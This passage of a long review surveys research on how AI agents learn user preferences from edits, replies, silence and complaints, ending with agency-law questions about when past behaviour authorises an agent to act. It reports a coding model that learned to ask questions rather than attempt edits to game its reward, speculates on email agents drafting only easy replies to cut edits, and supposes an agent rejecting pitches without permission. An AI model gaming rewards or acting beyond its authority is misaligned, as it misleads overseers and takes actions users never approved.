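CIPHER cut the user's edits to summaries by almost a third. Another version, which measured the similarity of contexts differently, cut edits to emails by 73%. Even so, the user made about five times as many edits as with an agent that knew the true preference.

When writing summaries, an agent that inferred one general preference from the user's edits did worse than an agent that learned nothing. A rule that suited bullet-point notes made stories for children worse, and the user had to fix them. So an agent that applies a correct lesson too widely can create more work for the user than one that ignores edits.

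Fewer edits don't necessarily mean the agent understood the user. Gao and colleagues checked whether each preference the agent inferred for a source resembled the true preference for that source more than those for the other sources. On emails, the version that needed the fewest edits passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed about 50% more edits. These figures varied a lot between runs, but an agent could plausibly reduce edits by writing inoffensive drafts without knowing what the user likes.

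The simulated user was also easier to learn from than a person, because it had fixed preferences and checked every draft against them. In a small test with humans, three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. On average, each made 211 edits to CIPHER's summaries and 98 to summaries written with the true preference. This suggests that CIPHER's output is reasonable by human standards, but the participants weren't expressing their own preferences.

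### Three ways to train on the same edit

With enough edits, a developer can train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that each edit supports three kinds of training. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$ in context $x$.

The edited text can serve as a model answer, which the model learns to imitate by maximizing the average of

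$$\log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

Alternatively, the edit can serve as a comparison, in which the edited text beats the draft. Training then maximizes the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. The formula rewards the model for making the edited text more likely and the draft less likely than they were under the original model.

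Finally, the size of the edit can serve as a cost. The developer trains a second model $f(x, y)$ to predict how much the user would edit a draft, and then minimizes the average of

$$f(x, y) + \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over drafts that the new model writes. Predictions may be poor for drafts unlike any in the data, so Misra and colleagues use the highest cost that any well-fitting prediction model gives.

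If a user changes "Best regards" to "Thanks", an agent that learns by imitation treats "Thanks" as the best possible ending, while one that learns by comparison treats it only as better than "Best regards". The two choice sets in Jeon and colleagues' work on corrections differ in the same way.

The best method depends on how thoroughly the user edits. Misra and colleagues prove that if the user has at least a 30% chance of turning any draft into the ideal text, the edited texts are at least 30% closer to the ideal than the drafts, measured by how much the probabilities of different texts differ. A model that imitates the edits can remain as far from the ideal as the edits are, however much data it has. Comparison avoids this limit but needs data that covers the kinds of text the new model might write. Learning from the amount of editing works best if that amount is simple to predict and the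 original model sometimes writes good drafts.

A developer may not know which kind of user to expect, so Misra and colleagues train several models and let a *bandit* algorithm choose among them while the agent is in use. For each new draft, it picks the model $\pi$ with the lowest score

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $N(\pi)$ is the number of drafts the model has written so far, $C(\pi)$ is the total cost of editing them, and $t$ counts all drafts. The first term is the average cost, and the second gives models with few drafts another chance. Suppose that after about twenty drafts, one model has averaged 0.30 over twelve drafts and another 0.40 over three. With $\alpha = 0.3$, their scores are about 0.15 and 0.10, so the algorithm tries the second model again despite its worse average.

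Misra and colleagues tested this on Gao and colleagues' two tasks, again using language models to simulate the users. A thorough editor fixed everything that conflicted with its preferences, while a partial editor fixed only a random selection of those conflicts each time. The table shows the average amount of editing in later use, as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
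|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and comparison together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation was far less useful for summaries when the training edits were partial. Comparison did badly on summaries with a thorough editor, and the researchers noticed that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves. The bandit was not the best method for any combination of task and editor, but it was never more than 0.16 worse than the best. Training on imitation and comparison together was almost exactly as safe, so the bandit's advantage is small. Misra and colleagues left out the cost-based method because it was hard to implement.

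They trained on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A user who edits twenty drafts every working day would take about two years to produce 10,000 examples, so these methods suit a company that combines many users' edits. CIPHER started to save work within 200 rounds, so it is a more realistic way to learn about one person.

### Why did "Best regards" become "Thanks"?

Suppose the agent drafts an email to the user's colleague Priya one evening, and the user changes "Best regards" to "Thanks". The user may prefer "Thanks" in general, may use it specifically with Priya, or may write more casually in the evening. If the agent keeps ending its drafts with "Best regards", each explanation predicts different edits.

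| Next draft | If it is general taste | If it is about Priya | If it is about the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Priya, evening | Changes it | Changes it | Changes it |
| To Priya, morning | Changes it | Changes it | Leaves it |
| To someone else, evening | Changes it | Leaves it | Changes it |
| To someone else, morning | Changes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Ten more evening emails to Priya wouldn't help the agent tell which explanation is right, but a morning email to Priya and an evening email to someone else could be enough. If the user leaves "Best regards" in both, the reason for the earlier edit was probably narrower than any of the three. Perhaps the user was thanking Priya for a favor.

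People don't fix every sign-off they dislike, so an edit is stronger evidence for a preference than an unchanged draft is against it. Suppose users who prefer "Thanks" change "Best regards" to "Thanks" 60% of the time, and other users do so 5% of the time. One such edit multiplies the odds that a user prefers "Thanks" by 12 (0.6/0.05). An unchanged draft divides those odds by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.4), so it takes about three unchanged drafts to cancel out one edit.

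If the agent switches to "Thanks" for everybody after the first edit, it will discover a mistake only when the user bothers to change a sign-off back. It would be safer to use "Thanks" with Priya and keep "Best regards" for everyone else until the user changes that too.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for organizing seminars by email, uses almost the same edit as an example in its instructions to a language model. The model must describe each change of style briefly, with its context, and must not infer motives. In the sample description, the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first writing to Jack about available dates. When the agent drafts a later email, it receives these descriptions and has to judge whether they suit the new recipient.

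This postpones the decision about scope until the agent knows more about the case. CIPHER instead interprets the edit immediately and stores only that interpretation and a numerical summary of the context, so it can't reconsider the original edit when new evidence arrives. But a description can also omit details that later matter. The one about Jack leaves out the time of day, so an agent relying on it could never discover that the user is more casual in the evening.

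DoubleAgents also learns from edits to plans. In another sample description, the user removes Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but keeps Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". The description comes close to inferring a motive, because it suggests that the user wants to invite faculty first. But the user may have removed Tracy and Jack because he or she had already asked them in person.

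Ten people tried the system with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Their average rating of the effort it took fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7, and one said they had made fewer edits because the system had picked up their style. It is unclear how much learning from edits contributed, because participants had also written explicit rules and gained a day's practice, and the study had no version without that learning. By the end, participants rated their comfort with letting the system draft emails at about 6.8 out of 7, but their comfort with letting it send them too at only 4.3.

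### Edits that add facts

Many edits don't reflect a user's preferences. A user may change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because a colleague phoned to reschedule, and an agent that interprets this as a preference might start proposing Thursdays to everyone.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined how common such edits are in medicine, using 30,000 patient visits for which a language model had drafted the clinical notes and a clinician had edited them. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, the clinician might have known a recent test result or remembered an unrecorded conversation.

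Training on these edits can teach a model to make things up, because it learns to produce details it has no way of knowing. Real clinicians' edits aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.5 edit draft hospital summaries to match ones clinicians had written. They then trained three small models on the results. All three covered more of what clinicians considered important but also made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5.

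The remedy was to split each edit into the smallest changes that had a single reason, check each change for support in the patient's earlier notes, and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement with little loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and for eight of them judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained with unsupported changes removed did at least as well as the original for nine.

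A personal agent could do something similar by checking whether "Thursday" appears in any message or calendar entry it could have read. If it doesn't, the user probably knew something the agent didn't. DoubleAgents uses a cruder rule that ignores changes to the content of emails, such as dates. This prevents the mistake about Thursdays but also discards useful evidence. For example, a user who always deletes the agent's offer of a phone call probably doesn't want it to offer calls, but the rule ignores those edits because they change the content.

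It is harder to tell personal taste from a correction anyone would make. Jeong and colleagues' automatic labels agreed with the experts on this for only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. The researchers wanted a model that suited clinicians in general, so they could remove edits labeled as personal, but a personal agent has to keep them because they are the edits it most needs to recognize.

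### Drafts the user leaves alone

A user who sends a draft unchanged may like it or may be in a hurry. Unchanged parts of an edited draft are ambiguous in the same way. If the user corrects the date and presses send, they may never have looked at the ending.

CIPHER treats a nearly unchanged draft as a sign that it guessed the user's preferences correctly. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because a language model asked to explain an almost empty edit would wrongly answer that the user has no preference. The rule worked in their experiment because the simulated user checked every draft. A busy person might accept a draft without checking it, and the agent could then store a wrong guess as confirmed and reuse it for similar emails.

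In code editors, researchers can check whether people keep the text they accept. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,696 users of a tool that suggests code for managing computer systems. Because a user can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it entirely, the researchers proposed counting a suggestion as accepted only if the user changes less than half of it and leaves its critical parts alone. By that measure, users accepted 49% of suggestions.

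*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) checked whether accepted suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were still in the file after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. It wasn't clear how long to wait. An email agent can't use this test because users can't edit a sent message, even if they regret it. The agent could look for a second email correcting the first, but people don't send corrections for small problems like a stiff greeting. The test would work better for documents and calendar entries, which users can keep changing.

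Timing can help identify choices that the user barely considered. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals. Likewise, if a user sends a 300-word draft two seconds after opening it, an agent could treat that as weak evidence of approval. A longer delay is less informative, because the user may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

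Whether people accept a suggestion also depends on when it appears and on their habits. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the acceptance rate rose from 18% to 34% after the system began using developers' behavior to decide when to show suggestions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers' past acceptance rates were among the features that best distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. So if a user sends 95% of drafts unchanged, another unchanged draft is weak evidence about its wording, but a rare edit deserves attention.

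Rejected text can also be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the right function but fills in the wrong details. Similarly, a user might delete a draft email and write their own around its one good point. The draft would score very badly on edit distance even though it helped the user.

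Edit distance is generally a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Correcting "I can come" to "I can't come" changes one word, while deleting a harmless thirty-word pleasantry removes thirty. An agent trained to minimize total edit distance would prioritize avoiding the pleasantry over getting the answer right.

Developers of coding tools have found that models trained on such measures drift toward whatever scores well. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made edits 2.3% more likely to last. But at one point the model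 learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. An email agent trained to minimize edits could similarly learn to improve its score by drafting only the easy replies and leaving the difficult ones to the user.

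## What do replies, deletions and silence tell an agent?

When a user rewrites a draft, the agent can see what they wanted instead. Most other mailbox actions are less informative. The user answers a message, deletes it, archives it or does nothing, and each has several ordinary explanations. Researchers have built software that learns from such actions since the early 1990s. More recent systems also learn from what people type to chatbots and from recordings of their screens.

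### Maes's mail agent

In a 1994 article quoted by Elon University, Pattie Maes of MIT described software that would act as a personal assistant and learn from its user and from other users' agents. Maes and Kozierok had already explained how such an agent could handle mail in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993).

The agent stored each action the user took with a description of the message, such as its sender, its subject words and whether the user had read it. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored messages (five, for example) and predicted that the user would do what they had done with those. It learned from past actions which features mattered, so the sender counted heavily if the user's choice of folder had usually depended on it.

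The agent then calculated how confident it was:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{N}$$

$n_{\text{pred}}$ is how many of the $N$ nearest messages the user treated in the predicted way, and $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance to the closest of them. The "other" terms are the same quantities for messages the user treated differently. The last factor lowers the confidence if few of the $N$ messages are really similar. Suppose $N$ is 5 and all five messages are similar. If the user filed four of them, the closest at a distance of 0.4, and deleted one at 0.8, the agent's confidence in filing is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 0.88. If the user had filed three and deleted two, with the closest of each at 0.4, it would be 0.33.

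The agent suggested an action when its confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence passed a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for deleting a message than for filing it. Because users decided how much the agent could do alone, it only had to estimate what they would do.

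That estimate works well for filing, where people mostly want what they usually do, but less well for the newsletter. If the user deleted the five most similar issues, the agent will predict with high confidence that they will delete the next one, and will probably be right. But if the agent deletes the issue on arrival, the user never sees the preview. A higher threshold wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the prediction is good.

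Maes and Kozierok tested the mail agent only on simulated users. They reported more detailed results for seven calendar agents, which learned to make mostly correct predictions over several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents' confidence was high for most of their correct predictions and almost none of their wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to take longer with real people, who are less consistent.

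### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google tried a similar idea on real mailboxes in August 2010, when Aberdeen (2010), in *Email overload?*, announced Priority Inbox. The feature sorted important mail from the rest without asking users what was important. As Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explain in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, it estimated

$$p = \Pr(a \in A,\; T_{\min} < t < T_{\max} \mid f, s)$$

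This is the probability that the user will take one of the actions $A$ that indicate importance, such as opening or answering the message, within a certain time. The minimum delay was under a day and the maximum was measured in days. The features $f$ describe the message and the user's history with its sender. The condition $s$ means that the user has had a chance to see the message; if they hadn't, the system learned nothing from their inaction.

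The system calculated $p$ from the sum of two scores, one from a model of all Gmail users and one representing how this user differed from them. Suppose the general model gives a newsletter a score of −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of action. If this user reads every issue, their personal model might add 2.5, raising the chance to 82%. Because of the general model, new users got reasonable predictions immediately.

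Priority Inbox predicted whether users would act on a message with an accuracy of about 80%, give or take 5 points. It was much more likely to miss mail that users acted on than to flag mail that they didn't. Aberdeen and colleagues didn't count all of these misses as errors, because many users also read mail that interests them but that they admit is unimportant. Opening a message therefore shows that it got the user's attention, but not necessarily that it was important.

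Users could also correct the labels by hand. On 160,000 messages that users had marked, the general model was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal models reduced this to 38%, and adding a personal threshold for "important" reduced it to 31%. These figures overstate the usual error rate, since people mostly mark messages when the system has made a mistake. Users varied widely in how much mail they wanted flagged, and Aberdeen and colleagues found no relation between this and their other actions. The system therefore couldn't learn each user's threshold by watching them and had to adjust it using their corrections.

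Accuracy was also two or three points higher for people who actively used Priority Inbox, a difference Aberdeen and colleagues attribute to how it presented mail. Because of position bias, an agent that measures its accuracy by what its user opens will partly be measuring its own influence on the user. Google employees with the feature spent 13% less time reading unimportant mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, though people who chose to use it may already have been more efficient.

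### What else could the action mean?

Both systems mostly predict actions, which they can do well without identifying the reasons behind them. To infer those reasons, an agent has to consider several explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

| What the user does | Possible explanations | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Replies quickly | They like hearing from the sender, feel obliged to answer, or want to end the matter | Whether they ever write first, and whether the reply asks a question |
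| Deletes a message | They don't want such mail, got what they needed from the preview, or had already dealt with it | Whether they opened it first, and whether the bill or form it concerned is already settled |
| Archives a message | They have finished with it, want to keep it, or are clearing the inbox | Whether they search for it later, and whether they archived it alone or with 200 others |
| Doesn't respond | They haven't seen it, haven't decided, don't intend to answer, or answered by phone | Whether they opened it, how long they usually take, and whether the meeting happens anyway |

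Silence is the hardest to interpret because it looks the same whatever the reason for it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the user does or doesn't intend to answer a message. If this user sends 90% of their intended answers within two days, then after two days of silence there is only a 9% chance that they still intend to answer. For a slower user who sends 30% within two days, the chance is 41%. For the quick user, it rises from 9% to 35% if they are as likely as not to have seen the message. An agent should therefore learn how fast its user normally answers, and check whether they have seen the message, before interpreting silence. If the unanswered message is the agent's own offer to do something, the agent also has to consider whether silence can count as consent.

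An agent can sometimes learn why a user hasn't replied to a message by showing it to them again. If the user accepts an unanswered invitation as soon as it reappears on a quiet morning, they had probably forgotten it. If they dismiss it, the agent at least knows they have seen it. This takes the user a few seconds, and the agent doesn't have to answer anyone on their behalf.

### What people type after a bad answer

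Agents that talk with their users can also treat replies as evidence of what those users want. Someone who asks a chatbot for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?" is giving a new instruction and also revealing that the first chart fell short. Developers would like to train models on such messages because people send many of them without being asked for feedback.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and labeled every follow-up message in about a hundred conversations. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Praise was rare, and it was sometimes misleading because some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. A model trained to seek praise could learn to answer such requests.

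Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint was useful for training. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, rewrote answers that users had complained about. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of rewritten answers. The table shows the models' scores after training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex ones.

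| Rewritten answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and training a model to guess unspoken wishes can make it follow clear instructions less closely. If so, a personal agent that gets better at guessing what its user wants could get worse at following the user's written instructions.

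Difficulty identifying complaints may also have been part of the problem. Liu and colleagues used a language model to pick them out, and in their test on fully labeled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were actually feedback.

### Is the feedback poor, or the judge?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback helps models improve their answers, and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They first took good answers to 500 difficult questions and damaged them in four ways, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Because they knew what was wrong with each answer, they could check whether a model had repaired it. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the answers with and without simulated feedback explaining the mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues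 then repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the problem. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one. The last column below covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't.

| Answers and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
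|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged on purpose, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Damaged on purpose, small model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did worst with the large model's revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that problems too hard for a strong model to find alone are also hard for a similar model to notice when judging. They also found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge tended to favor stylistic ones. In a smaller test on damaged answers, even telling the small model only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about 10 points, compared with 32 for a full explanation.

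The results on damaged answers are convincing because the researchers knew the right correction and a person checking a sample mostly agreed with the judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On real complaints it was only 0.24, so the rise from 70% to 89% and the finding that the judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases both depend on verdicts that a human often disagreed with. A revision also counted as "fixed" if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. Addressing the complaint doesn't establish that the answer was better overall, and the annotators said they couldn't be sure that the revisions hadn't introduced new mistakes.

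An intermediate result from Liu and colleagues supports both sides. When an automated scorer compared the two kinds of rewritten answers from LMSYS, it chose the one based on the complaint only 19% of the time. When the scorer was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the scorer lacking information about what the user wanted, but even with that information it didn't favor the answers that used the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models to test this, so the losses on WildBench remain unexplained.

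The most useful complaints for a personal agent are probably those that reflect one user's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded these, removing about half of the real feedback because it wouldn't apply to every user. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This doesn't justify making all pasta recipes vegan, but that person's agent should remember it.

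### Annoyance as a signal

Tone can be informative even when a message doesn't explain what went wrong. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model classified the sentiment of each follow-up message and labeled about 8% of all messages positive or negative. Developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of answers.

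The labels matched human judgments 75% of the time. At first, the model often labeled pasted error logs as user anger, so the researchers had it separate the developer's writing from computer output. An email agent would need a similar step to avoid attributing the anger in a forwarded complaint to its user.

Negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones, probably because people need to complain to get a better answer but gain little from praising a good one. An agent that hears nothing after a task shouldn't assume that the user either liked or disliked the result. Developers whose messages were more negative were less likely to keep using the assistant, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer can annoy a user who doesn't understand it.

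### Looking for motives across days of activity

A single deletion or complaint rarely reveals a motive, but a pattern across many activities might. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a person's screen for several days and looks for these patterns. One language model turns screenshots into factual observations. Another groups each day's observations and proposes a motive for each group, then groups those motives across days and proposes a motive for each new group.

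The same observation can belong to several groups and suggest something different in each. Someone who is juggling administrative tasks and volunteers for more may tend to take on too much. If they also have several urgent projects unfinished, they may be using the small tasks to put off the big ones.

Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mostly reported facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the new statements much higher for revealing something important about them (1.17 versus −0.37) and slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 versus 1.72), though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Another twelve people rated actions that an agent proposed to take for them. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task's context.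 Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

These ratings show that people recognized themselves in the statements, but the statements could still be false. People readily accept vague descriptions of their personality, such as horoscopes, as accurate. A stronger test would mix in statements generated from someone else's screen and check whether participants rated those lower.

The mistakes participants did notice were of two kinds. The system's output described one person's cooking with friends as in tension with their research, and they agreed but didn't think the tension was a problem. The system had correctly identified how they spent their time but added a judgment about how they should spend it. Another participant was recorded during spring break, and the system treated her week off as part of her character. A longer record would correct the second mistake but not necessarily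 the first.

### Finding a preference and acting on it

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents against known preferences, so they don't rely on people's opinions of the results. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks for an agent to complete on copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and a map site. A user might ask how long a trip takes without mentioning that they cycle, and the agent has to work that out from records of the user's past actions.

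| What the agent had | Tasks completed by the best model |
|---|---|
| No history | 9% |
| The user's past activity | 16% |
| A full list of the user's preferences | 68% |
| The one preference that mattered | 83% |

Human annotators identified the preference behind past activity 86% of the time, so the records usually contained enough evidence to infer it. But each record they saw contained one preference, while the agent first had to find the right records. The agent also looked at only two records, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, summarized what they revealed. The 16% therefore reflects this design as much as the models, and newer models may do better. The drop from 83% to 68% shows that agents often failed to use the right preference for the task even when they didn't have to infer it.

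Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, found a similar problem in 6,962 tasks based on long, invented conversation histories, in which only one exchange in a hundred was relevant on average. In one example, a user who likes spicy food and recently had a wisdom tooth removed asks the agent to order dinner. Agents could recall the operation when asked, but typically ordered something spicy anyway. All the models compared were better at answering questions about a preference than at acting on it.

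Standard models that searched the history for relevant passages scored between 55% and 70%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67%, and 82% when a more elaborate agent had it search from several angles and write a plan for applying the preferences before acting. These scores can't be compared directly with those in AdaptArena, because Song and colleagues gave partial credit for each requirement an answer met, and a sensible answer will meet some by luck. Scores generally rose when a task depended on two pieces of evidence instead of one, but often fell with three.

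In both benchmarks, language models generated the histories from preferences chosen in advance. Real people have preferences that no designer chose, and they do many things for no lasting reason.

### Gwern's case for modeling one person

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) argues that all of this personalizes agents too little. Most agents use the same model for everyone and add some notes about the user. Branwen proposes continually training a separate model on one person's emails, chats and corrections until it can predict what that person would say and judge plans as they would. When the model is unsure, it should ask the person, then train on the answer so that it never needs to ask that question again.

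The questions are central to the proposal. Branwen points out that when a system learns from random examples, its error typically shrinks only with the square root of their number, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. Well-chosen questions can be much faster, because if each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten answers can narrow a thousand down to one. People's answers are rarely that clean, but the agent could still learn more about the newsletter by asking "Do you get what you need from the subject line?" than by observing another hundred deletions. Branwen thinks an agent that never asks isn't trustworthy, and that a good one would eventually need to ask only a few hard questions a day.

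Branwen also argues that only the user can judge such an agent, by how often they endorse its work, how much they edit its drafts and how well it predicts them over time. These measures would come from a real user rather than the invented ones in the benchmarks, but drafts the user approved without reading would still count in the agent's favor.

The proposal is still mostly untested. Branwen has founded a startup to pursue it and planned a first prototype for summer 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own writing and chat logs, far more than most people have. Even with enough data, a model that imitates someone perfectly will also imitate their hasty deletions and the invitations they accept out of habit. Branwen wants it to produce what the person would have said, "but better", and it would have to learn what they consider better from their answers and corrections, because imitation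 alone doesn't reveal that.

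## When does a user's past behavior give an agent permission to act?

An agent can know exactly what its user would do with a message and still not be allowed to do it for them. Suppose it has watched the user delete sales pitches for a year and correctly concludes that the user dislikes them. That doesn't entitle it to send the salespeople a rejection, because a rejection is a message to somebody else in the user's name, and the user has only ever deleted the pitches. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* to argue that a preference doesn't imply authorization.

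A user can also authorize an action they dislike, such as paying a parking fine they resent. According to Chen and colleagues, permission depends on who proposed an arrangement, whether the other side accepted or changed it, and where it applies.

A user's past behavior may sometimes give an agent permission to act. People have long acted for each other on incomplete instructions, and courts have had to decide when a person's conduct was enough to authorize someone else to act on their behalf.

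### How human agents get authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to take an action if they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to take it, based on what the principal has conveyed to them through words or conduct.

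A year of deleted pitches doesn't give an agent permission to act. The agent has to believe that the user wants it to act, and the deletions show only that the user doesn't want the pitches. The user also wasn't communicating anything to the agent by deleting them. That could change if the user said, "Watch how I handle pitches for a month, then do the same." The deletions would then work much like instructions, though they would permit the agent only to delete pitches, not to answer them.

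No principal spells out everything, so an agent's authority also covers what the principal's words or conduct imply. The section of the Restatement quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant whose boss asks them to send a document by overnight mail. The assistant can choose the courier, but if the boss set a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may have to pay the difference.

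A user's preferences matter when an agent interprets a permission it already has. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that agents must interpret instructions as they reasonably think the principal would wish at the time they act. Suppose a user has told an agent to decline sales pitches, and a current supplier sends a renewal offer. The agent can use everything it has learned from the user's behavior to judge whether the instruction covers the offer.

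Past conduct can also give an agent authority that nobody stated. Quimbee's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* describes a 1990 Kentucky case about a church that regularly hired Bill Hogan to paint its building and routinely let him hire his brother Sam to help. In 1986 a church elder hired Bill again, and neither mentioned a helper. Bill brought in Sam, who was injured on the job and claimed workers' compensation from the church. The court found that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam, and Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* identifies past practice as a major factor.

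One earlier occasion is usually not enough to infer permission. In *Central Surety & Ins. Corp. v. O. & S. Wholesale Co., Inc.*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a single insurance document fell far short of the "series of acts" that would let a court infer authority for similar acts.

The church had tolerated something its agent did. If it had only hired its own helpers for years while Bill watched, he would have had a much weaker claim to hire one for it. The Restatement's comment on this point, quoted in DeMott's *Ratification*, likewise concerns whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions by the agent and acquiesced in them. So if past behavior can authorize a personal agent, the relevant record is mostly how the user responded to the agent's earlier actions, rather than how the user handled their own mail.

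This leaves an agent whose offer to decline sales pitches went unanswered without permission to decline them, because the user has conveyed nothing and has not tolerated any earlier rejections. Suppose the agent rejected a few pitches anyway and reported each one, and the user read the reports for three months without objecting. By analogy with the church, the agent might then have authority to reject similar pitches. That result is uncomfortable because the agent would have gained permission by acting without it. Human agents have some reason not to try this, because they have a duty to stay within their authority and can be liable if they don't.

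Actual authority depends on what the principal conveys to the agent, while *apparent authority* depends on what the principal's words or conduct convey to a third party (New York State Bar Association, 2020). If a user tells a supplier "my assistant handles all our orders", the supplier may be able to hold the user to an order that the user had privately told the assistant not to place. This rule protects the supplier but doesn't give the assistant permission, so an agent can't justify sending a message by pointing out that the recipient will believe it was authorized.

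### Approval after the fact

A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorized act by approving it afterward. The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorized all along, according to the Restatement's definition in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*.

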